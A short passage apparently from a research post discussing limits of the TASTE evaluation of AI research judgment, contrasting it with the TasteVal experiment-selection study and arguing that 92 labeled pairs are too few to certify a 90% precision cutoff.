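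A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. The low scores also don't show that models lack research judgment in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models and 24 human experts chose experiments to solve research problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the computing time. Models in that test could learn from the result of each experiment, while a judge of proposals has to predict whether an idea will work.

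The 92 pairs in *TASTE* would also be too few to certify a cutoff. At 25% coverage, 23 of them would lie above the cutoff, and with so few, the exact bound for a 90% target allows no errors. A filter with a true precision of 90% would pass that test only 9% of the time. For tasks like this, a developer should pay experts to label the pairs, or wait for results that show which response was better.
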